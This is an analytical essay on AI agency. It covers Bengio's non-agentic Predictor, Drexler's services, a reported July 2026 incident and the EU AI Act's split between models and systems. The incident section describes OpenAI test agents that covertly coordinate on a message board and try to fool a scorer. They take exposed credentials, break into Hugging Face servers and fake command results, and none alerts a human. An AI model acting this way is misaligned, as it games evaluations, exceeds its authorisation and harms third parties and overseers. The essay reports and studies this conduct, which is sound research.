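The fixed data, consequence invariance and the bound on dangerous Predictors are relevant to the first claim. Experiments that trained many Predictors and searched them for coordinated errors would be too. The main gap is that a network may hold information that never appears in its verbal explanations. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this problem, and that a planner hidden in the weights remains possible. They argue that such a planner could do damage only if it showed up in the explanations or sustained the kind of coordinated error that their theorem makes improbable.

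To judge the second claim, we need to know who can query the Predictor, what an agent built on it would be worth, and what the law allows. Even a perfect proof that the Predictor has no goals would not change these facts. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused in the wrong hands. It also reports that he acknowledges most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly. Both points count against the second claim but not the first.

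Taken literally, the second claim also conflicts with LawZero's own plans. The safety case excludes deliberate misuse and agents built on the Predictor, and LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions. LawZero could still hope that nobody will build an *unguarded* agent. Its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that separate, auditable code will handle any actions the wider system needs to take. That would be an advantage, because an inspector can read the goal G in the program that sells the flat but cannot read a goal off a language model's weights.

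According to the 2025 proposal, more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the correct probabilities and so make it more trustworthy. But the same improvement would make the flat-selling program better at reaching whatever goal someone typed into it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Even a Predictor that nobody has turned into an agent can affect the world, because people read its answers. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the Predictor's published estimate of that chance is below 50 per cent. If the estimate is 50 per cent or above, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 per cent. An estimate of either 5 or 90 per cent would be correct once published, so a system optimised only for accuracy could give either one, and its answer would determine whether the bank was likely to survive.

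Other cases have no correct answer. Suppose a road has an 80 per cent chance of a traffic jam, but drivers avoid it whenever the published estimate is 50 per cent or more, which reduces the chance to 20 per cent. Every published number will be wrong, because an estimate below 50 per cent leaves the chance at 80 per cent.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system about an imaginary world in which its answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. A second instance of the system would then judge whether releasing the answer might do harm. This gives a single answer in each case, 5 per cent for the bank and 80 per cent for the road. But the road figure is for a day when nobody sees the forecast, so it misinforms a driver who reads it.

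The 2026 safety case treats the release of a prediction as an action with effects of its own. A released number q for a statement y should satisfy this condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here x is the question's context. The Predictor estimates what would follow from releasing each possible number, and the scaffold picks one that would still be accurate after its release. If there are several such numbers, as with the bank, the scaffold chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there are none, as with the road, it picks the number with the smallest mismatch, which would be 50 per cent, wrong by 30 points.

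This moves the choice out of the Predictor but doesn't eliminate it. A scaffold that publishes 5 per cent because the bank will then survive is acting as an agent, in a very limited way, because it chooses its output for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want all such choices to be in code that people can inspect. People can then see which rule the code follows, but a bank and its competitors may disagree about which rule it should follow.

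Consequence invariance doesn't rule out every kind of steering by the Predictor either. In another of their examples, a number moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to published predictions. The Predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike, so it can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, but it could still steer it towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

### Drexler's services

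In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that very capable AI need not be a single mind. It could be a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources, such as translating a document, designing a part or proposing a plan. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding what it can do, and agents would be one of its many products.

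Bengio treats one very general predictor as the system and asks whether it has goals. Drexler treats the service for each task as a separate system, which can be extremely good at its task without having goals about what happens after it delivers the result. In both proposals, general intelligence doesn't require an agent, and people decide how to connect the parts.

An agent can be built entirely from tools. The program that sells the flat could consist of four services: one lists possible actions, one estimates their results as numbers, one picks the highest number and one carries out the instruction it receives. No single service chooses actions for their effect on the sale, so someone who fully inspected each one would find only tools. The program as a whole does choose actions for that effect, because the results return to the service that makes the estimates and the cycle repeats until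 the flat is sold.

Whether services form an agent depends on how they are connected. If a person reads the estimates and decides each time whether to act, the same four services are that person's tools. A thousand services that work on unrelated requests don't form an agent just because they run in the same data centre. Drexler made the converse point that a system composed of rational agents need not be a rational agent, and a market is a familiar example. An inspector therefore can't tell whether a system is an agent from whether its parts are, and would have to apply the causal test to the whole arrangement.

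The 2026 guarantee applies to a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it still holds when several Predictors interact, which matters for any safety case that covers one component at a time.

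## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone on its own task, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. For that investigation, two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and records.

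### From impossible tasks to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

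About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full abilities.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service the agents used to install software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board, and by the end of 13 July they had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

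The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags would have passed. Instead of submitting them, hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

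OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the tasks. METR thinks most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Information about the scorer or access to it appeared as a reason for joining in the records of 97 agents, and solutions or records of earlier attempts appeared in those of 89. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30 per cent.

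METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. They came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Still, on either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

### What the weights carried

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Over one of the training runs that led to the internal model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not meant to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

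Agents had been leaving each other notes on the same internal service since May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the notes, and two days later agents started a new message board. They could not have got the idea by reading the old notes, so it must have come from the weights or from something OpenAI hadn't changed, such as the impossible tasks. The weights are a likely source because the internal model had trained while the earlier message board existed.

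But the tendency also depends heavily on the scaffold, as in the experiments that compared harnesses. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and it calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

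If the figure holds up, it has two possible explanations. The production instructions might mask a tendency the model still has, or the model might have the tendency only when its instructions set few limits. Both explanations predict the same low rate in the product, but they predict different behavior if a user persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

"Agent" is a poor description of the weights here, because the same weights were running in a very large number of separate processes, which had different tasks and sometimes worked against each other. The weights tended to produce agents that behaved this way under certain conditions, and that tendency was a good enough reason for OpenAI to block access to the weights. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with this family of models, and two days later it stopped training and running models derived from the one that led the attack.

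### One running agent

METR uses "agent" to mean a single run of a model and its scaffold on one task. This use fits well with the causal definition by Kenton and colleagues, who describe an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects.

The unused flags are good evidence of this. An agent that followed the rule "submit the flag once you have it" would have submitted one and passed. These agents held back because they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, and some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags for the same reason. They were wrong about the scorer, but their behaviour fits the consequences they expected. Telling some of them that the scorer would accept the flags, then seeing whether they submitted them, would have tested this directly.

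Another agent had planned to interfere with the scoring process at the end of its run. In its written reasoning, it compared actions by their expected effects and estimated that the interference would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20 per cent. It therefore removed its code minutes before submitting.

METR found that other agents often had no clear plan for how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and opportunistic exploration appeared in the records of 44 of the 100. Agents can also falsify parts of their own records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked command results, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

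The agents usually knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account because it considered this social engineering. Such objections rarely stopped the agents. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

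Since nearly all the agents ran on the same weights, differences like these probably came mostly from what each agent had read and from chance. A single cautious run is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do in the next run.

### The group

The agents divided up the work, and some of it outlasted the agents that had started it. The agent that set up the main message board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

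Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably crash their runs or make their own tasks impossible to finish, because the results might help the others. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR judges that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR investigated.

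The group also changed course when its prospects changed. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. This doesn't require a collective agent, just as everyone in a street may put up an umbrella when it starts to rain because each person wants to stay dry, without the street having a goal of its own.

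To find out whether the group was an agent, an experimenter would have to change what an action did for the group while keeping its effect on the individual the same. The risky experiments come closest to this. An agent that thought it had already failed its task had little to lose by volunteering for one, but nothing to gain for itself. It volunteered because the others would benefit. If the agents had learned that nobody could read the results, they would presumably have stopped volunteering.

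Much of the coordination was poor. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others overwrote shared files or posted under the wrong name. METR also warns that the AI systems it used for the analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The word "agent" therefore fits the group to some degree, but only for a few days and only with respect to its aim of fooling the scorer. This was a milder case than the accidental collective that worried Jørgensen and colleagues, because most members were already trying to do something close to the group's aim.

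The group's boundary is also hard to define. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, with different post-training, found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's service and used it to regain administrator access. These agents were new members of the old group if it included the stored messages and files, but a new group if only running agents counted.

After 6 July the stored messages were gone, but agents running on the same weights rebuilt the message board. On 19 July the weights were different, but the stored material let the new agents continue what others had begun. An investigator would have trouble explaining the first event from the stored material alone, or the second from the weights alone.

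### OpenAI's arrangement and staff

The broadest thing the words could describe is the whole evaluation, including its tasks, settings and shared services, and the people who ran it. Several of OpenAI's choices made the attack more likely. The agents shared one software service, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board.

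Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signals that OpenAI failed to act on. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without authorisation. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, while its incident-response leaders still did not know how significant the message board was.

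OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

An arrangement that includes OpenAI's staff can also count as an agent. Its aim was to measure what the models could do, and its staff changed the procedure when they saw a problem. But nobody chose the attack to serve that aim, and agents that cheat make the measurements less useful. So the arrangement was an agent that ran a test, while the attack came from the agents inside it. Still, the staff were the only people who could have fixed the tasks, separated the agents or stopped the runs in June, which is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible whether or not we call the arrangement the agent.

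### Access that nobody granted

OpenAI gave the agents the ability to install software, but the agents obtained most of what mattered for the attack themselves, including a way to communicate, an internet connection, other people's Hugging Face credentials and the use of a third party's rented computing environment. In Stix and colleagues' terms, they had gained affordances without the corresponding permissions. People who apply the counterfactual test usually imagine instead that someone gives the system more access.

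If nearness is measured by the capabilities a system can reach, the supposedly isolated arrangement had been close to a harmful one all along, because the attack did not require a person to edit the model or connect it to anything.

The events before July strengthen the answer. By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way onto the internet, and that day some of them used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July attack, but it was the same behaviour on a smaller scale. OpenAI closed the known routes in early July, and by 8 July agents had found another one, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a single flaw.

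If nearness means probability, the answer depends on the bearer. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board, so a typical single run was fairly far from joining an attack. For the whole set of runs, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one agent makes the necessary discovery:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one agent makes the discovery, n is the number of agents, and the formula treats their chances as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 1 in 10,000 and n is 20,000. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is then about 86 per cent. Once the agents can share what they find, they can all use that agent's discovery.

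An evaluator who tests one agent at a time could therefore correctly report that each is unlikely to escape, yet be badly wrong about the risk from 20,000 of them. A description of the system should include the number of copies and any service they share, even though neither changes the weights or the scaffold.

The phrase "all along" involves some hindsight. An evaluator in June could not have listed everything the agents could reach, because they used previously unknown software flaws and credentials that strangers had left exposed. Past behaviour shows only the minimum that agents can reach, since they may have failed to reach something only because they had not tried long enough. The evidence from May had already shown that this minimum was quite high.

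Nobody has established how close the arrangement came to something worse. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigations of this kind to ask whether agents would have been willing to go further in different circumstances. Asking this would apply the counterfactual test to a real case, but it was outside the scope that METR agreed with OpenAI.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that most questions about safety have no answer until someone specifies the context in which a model operates.

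Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an e-mail to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The e-mail may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown. To avoid ever writing a phishing e-mail, a model would have to refuse to write any e-mails. They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as e-mail scanners, belong outside the model.

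That argument depends on the model lacking information, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had the information they needed. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. A model with different dispositions could have stopped at that point, as at least one agent did. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this problem. They were writing mainly about misuse, and said their argument applied less to accidents and to *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI classifies the agents' conduct as reward hacking.

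Their broader conclusion is stronger than the phishing argument. If the production harness really reduces attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, nobody can say how safe the model is without specifying how it is being run.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They draw on the causal definition in *Discovering Agents* and set three conditions for what they call functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when those relations change. They argue that a system of simple agents, people and surroundings can meet these conditions more fully than its parts do, so researchers who study models one at a time will underestimate both capabilities and risks.

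The message board gave the agents capabilities that an evaluation of the model alone would have missed. They used it to keep shared records of what had failed, build on each other's discoveries and gather information about the scorer that no single agent could have used, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

The incident is weaker evidence that agency emerges from simple parts. Miehling and colleagues say a language model grasps outcomes only by association, meaning it has learned which responses tend to go with which prompts. The agents in July planned experiments, changed one thing at a time and revised their theories when predictions failed. They were agents before they found each other, and working as a group let them do more. The paper also describes a human who supplies the task and approves certain actions. OpenAI's staff supplied the individual tasks, but the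 agents chose the group's projects themselves.

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or the context of deployment, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

A stronger reply is that the same weights carry the same tendencies into every deployment, so repairing one test environment leaves a dangerous tendency in place everywhere else the weights are used. For example, OpenAI was selling access to GPT-5.6 Sol when some agents running on that model, with fewer safeguards, joined the attack. OpenAI's customers were therefore using a model that could do the same under other conditions.

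Those conditions still matter because the weights carry with them a tendency to behave in certain ways in certain arrangements. On this reading, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the weights have no single rate of harm, even though changing the weights could, as their critics rightly say, lower the rate in many arrangements at once.

Even with a good harness, many attacks can occur if agents run often enough. Suppose agents attacked outside systems in 5 per cent of runs in a bare test environment, and the production harness reduced this to 0.05 per cent. A million runs would still produce about 500 attacks, though a customer with a few dozen runs would probably never see one.

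Researchers would also need to run different models in the same setting to separate the effects of the weights from those of the arrangement. OpenAI's test included two models, but OpenAI hasn't published how many agents ran on each, so the 95 and 5 per cent shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to attack. If 95 per cent of all the agents launched had used the internal model, agents on the two models would have been equally likely to take part.

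METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards in other incidents. The behavior is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to one set of weights. But these companies may train and test their models in similar ways, so these cases don't show whether the training or the test arrangement is responsible.

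## The EU AI Act's line between models and systems

A law has to assign each duty to somebody, even though researchers can leave open whether safety is a property of a model or of its surroundings. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has one set of rules for AI models and another for AI systems, and the two sets often apply to different companies.

### Two definitions

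The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Both a program that recommends a purchase and one that makes the purchase can meet this definition. Changing "report" to "execute" in Karnofsky's sketch would therefore not put the program in a different legal category.

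Article 3 defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems, but it doesn't define "AI model" on its own. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, states that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A website that runs a chat model is therefore a system, and the model is one component of it.

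The Act's distinction between models and systems is roughly the one between the weights and the scaffolded system. The Act has no separate category for the deployment, but other definitions cover parts of it. A system's *intended purpose* includes the context and conditions of its use, and a *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

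However, "model" doesn't mean quite the same as "weights". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because developers keep retraining, compressing and merging their models. The Commission therefore counts everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the weights can change many times while the model legally stays the same. If someone else fine-tunes the model, the result may count as a new model, even if its weights are identical to those the original developer would have produced.

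The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models.

### Who answers for what

The *provider* of a model or system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model's provider must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

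A provider has further duties if its model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The duties of a system's provider instead depend mainly on what the system is for.

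A company that builds its own model into its own product has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider. If one company supplies the model and another builds the system, each is usually responsible for its own part. But if a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model on the EU market, and another company sells a system containing the model there anyway, the second company becomes the model's provider. Responsibility for the model can therefore depend on the terms of its licence, even when the weights are the same.

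### Tools that count towards a model's risk

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, using criteria listed in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, and the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that such factors can be decisive.

This blurs the line between models and systems, because weights have no access to tools until someone provides it. "Access" might cover only tools that the developer supplies or trains the model to use. It might also cover tools that customers connect, in which case the developer's legal duties could depend on what its customers build. The Commission's page doesn't specify which meaning applies.

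The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) departs more openly from the Act's distinction between models and systems. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but signatories also agree to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

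According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories have to examine a model's affordances as a source of risk, alongside its capabilities and propensities. The Code also suggests a new, lighter evaluation when a model's affordances change, among other times. Sharkey and colleagues similarly recommended an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's access. When signatories review their safety procedures, they must consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months, which sets a time limit on "somewhat more access", at least for that review.

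The Commission's treatment of safeguards fits Lewis's view of dispositions. A provider whose model has passed the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. Safeguards may prevent harm without removing the model's tendency to cause it, just as packing may protect a glass that is still fragile. Safeguards count later, when the provider has to show that it is reducing the risk.

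### When a change is large enough

For systems, the Act's test is *substantial modification*. It applies to changes made after a system reaches the market, and refers back to the *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. On the most natural reading, a change is substantial if:

the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose

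This test depends on whether the provider planned for the change, not on measures such as the change's size or cost. If two companies add the same payment function to identical systems, the change may be substantial for only one of them, because the other had its system assessed with payments in mind. This gives providers a reason to plan ahead, but also to describe their plans as broadly as an assessor will allow.

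For models, the Commission uses computing cost. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative sign of such a difference is:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original

The guidelines also give a common estimate of training compute for large language models, 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the modifier retrains the whole model in the ordinary way, P stays the same and cancels out, so the rule becomes:

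D for the modification > ⅓ × D for the original

To become a provider, someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to train it on more than 5 trillion more. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, but also takes on the systemic-risk duties if they applied to the original model.

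The compute threshold can miss smaller changes that have large effects. Sharkey and colleagues cited a highly effective fine-tuning method that needed at most 1 per cent of the original training compute, well below the roughly one third that would make the person using it a provider.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP for a modifier who knows this and about a thirtieth of that for one who doesn't. Two people could therefore make the same change to the same model, and only the less informed one would meet the criterion for becoming its provider.

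### A shop adds a loop and a payment account

Suppose a furniture shop in the EU pays for access to another company's chat model, which the AI Act classifies as a model with systemic risk. The shop's website uses the model to answer questions about deliveries. A programmer at the shop then adds a control loop and connects it to the shop's payment account. The program can now refund customers and order replacement parts, and it keeps working on a complaint until it is settled, although nobody has trained the model further.

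The shop's system has gone from something like a tool to something like an agent. But the shop used no compute to modify the model, which puts it below any threshold, so the developer is still the model's only provider. The shop was probably already both the provider and the deployer of an AI system, because it had built the first version and put it into service under its own name. The table shows how the new version affects the developer's and the shop's duties.

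| Duty | Who has it | Effect of the loop and payment access |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Developer | None |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risk | Developer | Same duty, possibly with more to assess |
| Avoiding prohibited manipulation | Shop | Same duty, with more ways to break it |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Shop | Extends to new people the program contacts |
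| Requirements for high-risk systems | Shop, if the use is high-risk | None, unless the use changes |

The developer may never hear of the shop, but if it sells access to its model for use in loops, it can hardly claim that a program like this one was unforeseeable. The shop's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI depends on whom the program contacts. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers, explains that an agent that communicates only with other machines falls outside this rule. The program would have to identify itself as an AI when it e-mails a supplier's staff, but not when it places an order through the supplier's software.

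A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or is used in one of eight contexts, which, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, include biometrics, education and employment. Settling complaints about sofas isn't one of those contexts, and payment access doesn't make a system high-risk by itself. If the shop used the same model to shortlist job applicants, the system could be high-risk even without a loop or a payment account.

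It would then have to meet requirements including risk management, activity logs and human oversight, which Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) summarises in *High-risk AI systems*. These requirements start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act therefore requires human oversight of a program that only ranks applicants, but has no equivalent requirement for one that spends the shop's money on its own.

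### The Commission on agents in 2026

Commission statements in 2026 are consistent with this reading. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in April that the Act covers AI agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems. MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* added that her answer had raised questions about whether an agent always qualifies as an AI system.

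The European Commission doesn't treat agents as a separate category on its page about them. It says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system, because it usually has an interface. The Commission says only "typically" because "agent" has no legal definition and people use the word for different things. Like an interface, a loop and a payment connection would presumably count as further components, so an agent without a screen for users could still be a system.

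*European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a May note from the law firm ECIJA, tells clients that the Act fully covers agents. ECIJA treated the Commission's position as settled, but the Commission describes its views as preliminary.

The Commission also uses "agent" loosely, for something that takes input from its environment and acts based on that input, which would include a thermostat. This loose usage does little harm as long as no duty depends on the word, but a future rule written only for agents would need a narrower definition.

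### Testing for what others could build

AI companies' own safety policies often take a wider view of what a model might become. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that seven included a commitment to test models in ways that don't underestimate their full capabilities. This involves *elicitation*, which means trying to get a model to show everything it can do, for example by adding tools or improving the prompt.

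Some of these policies contain a version of the counterfactual test. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk depends on what a model could do if someone connected it to tools and laboratory equipment. This attributes the capability to the model and treats the tools and equipment as additional affordances. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by the harm that could follow without any safeguards, so safeguards that would mask a capability don't affect the result.

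Under the Code of Practice, every signatory that provides a systemic-risk model commits to elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that a signatory's methods must match both what potential misusers could do and how the signatory expects people to use the model. The suggested methods include changing the scaffold, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computing power used in a test.

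A company that accepts this has committed itself to accounting for a range of near changes to its model. A change counts as near if expected misusers could make it, or if it is probable given the model's expected use. If someone later turns the model into a dangerous agent with a scaffold that was within an expected attacker's abilities, the company can't reasonably reply that the scaffold wasn't part of its model.

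Elicitation can also fill some of the gap left by the one-third rule. The Commission transfers duties to someone who makes a larger modification partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how it will change the risk. That suggests the developer should foresee the effects of many smaller modifications, and the obvious way is to test fine-tuned versions.

But elicitation mainly measures what a model can do, and whether it acts as an agent depends on how it tends to behave. Signatories of the Code must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, but including propensities is optional. A developer could therefore find that its model can empty a payment account without learning whether it tends to try. Elicitation also carries risks, since the Hugging Face attack began in a test of this kind.

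### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to particular models or uses. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They compare this approach with the regulation of insurance and financial services, where American regulators already supervise companies because risky products change quickly.

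Their main example of the alternative is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before replying. A much smaller version, o1-mini, would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold, even though it was better at coding than many leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, because more capability comes from scaffolds and from compute used after training. The furniture shop's loop is a small example, because it adds abilities without more training compute.

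They also warned that lawmakers would struggle to define training compute. Eleven days after their paper appeared, the Commission published answers to some of their questions. A developer that generates 100 private training examples and keeps 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments with such data if it discards the results. When it uses a larger model to train a small one, it doesn't have to count the compute that trained the larger model either.

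These answers make the rule usable, but the last one supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection. A small model can acquire much of a large one's skill while only a fraction of the compute behind that skill counts towards the small model's threshold. The Commission could still designate the small model under Annex XIII, but it would first have to identify it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reach a similar conclusion about inspections. They want independent auditors to examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including its computing hardware, its management and the systems it uses only internally. Otherwise auditors may make what the paper calls an *abstraction error*, for example by testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation.

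The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for auditing the company. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and testing its weights would not have revealed the shared software service or the staff's decision to let the test continue after an alert. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they reach the market, so a purely internal model may fall outside it, but an audit of the company would include that model.

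Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. For example, an auditor could approve the shop's program for as long as a person confirms each refund. If the shop removed that person, the approval would end, and nobody would have to decide whether the program was still the same system. However, the two highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance aren't yet feasible, so for now auditors would still have to trust some of what a company tells them.

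There are good reasons to keep some rules for models and uses, and Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise the usual ones. Rules for models place most of the burden on a few developers and leave users free to apply the technology, while rules for uses let developers experiment. They respond that rules for uses can also be a heavy burden, since the cost of compliance may discourage people from adopting AI at all. But they don't want to abolish either kind. Their proposal leaves out narrow systems, such as insurance claims software, and allows requirements for particular models within a wider set of rules for the company.

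A spending threshold is also a rough proxy. It would miss the furniture shop and any small company that built something dangerous cheaply. One reason to keep rules about use is that a regulator who supervised only the model's developer would have no authority over the shop's payment account, even though the possible losses depend mostly on the spending limit the shop sets.

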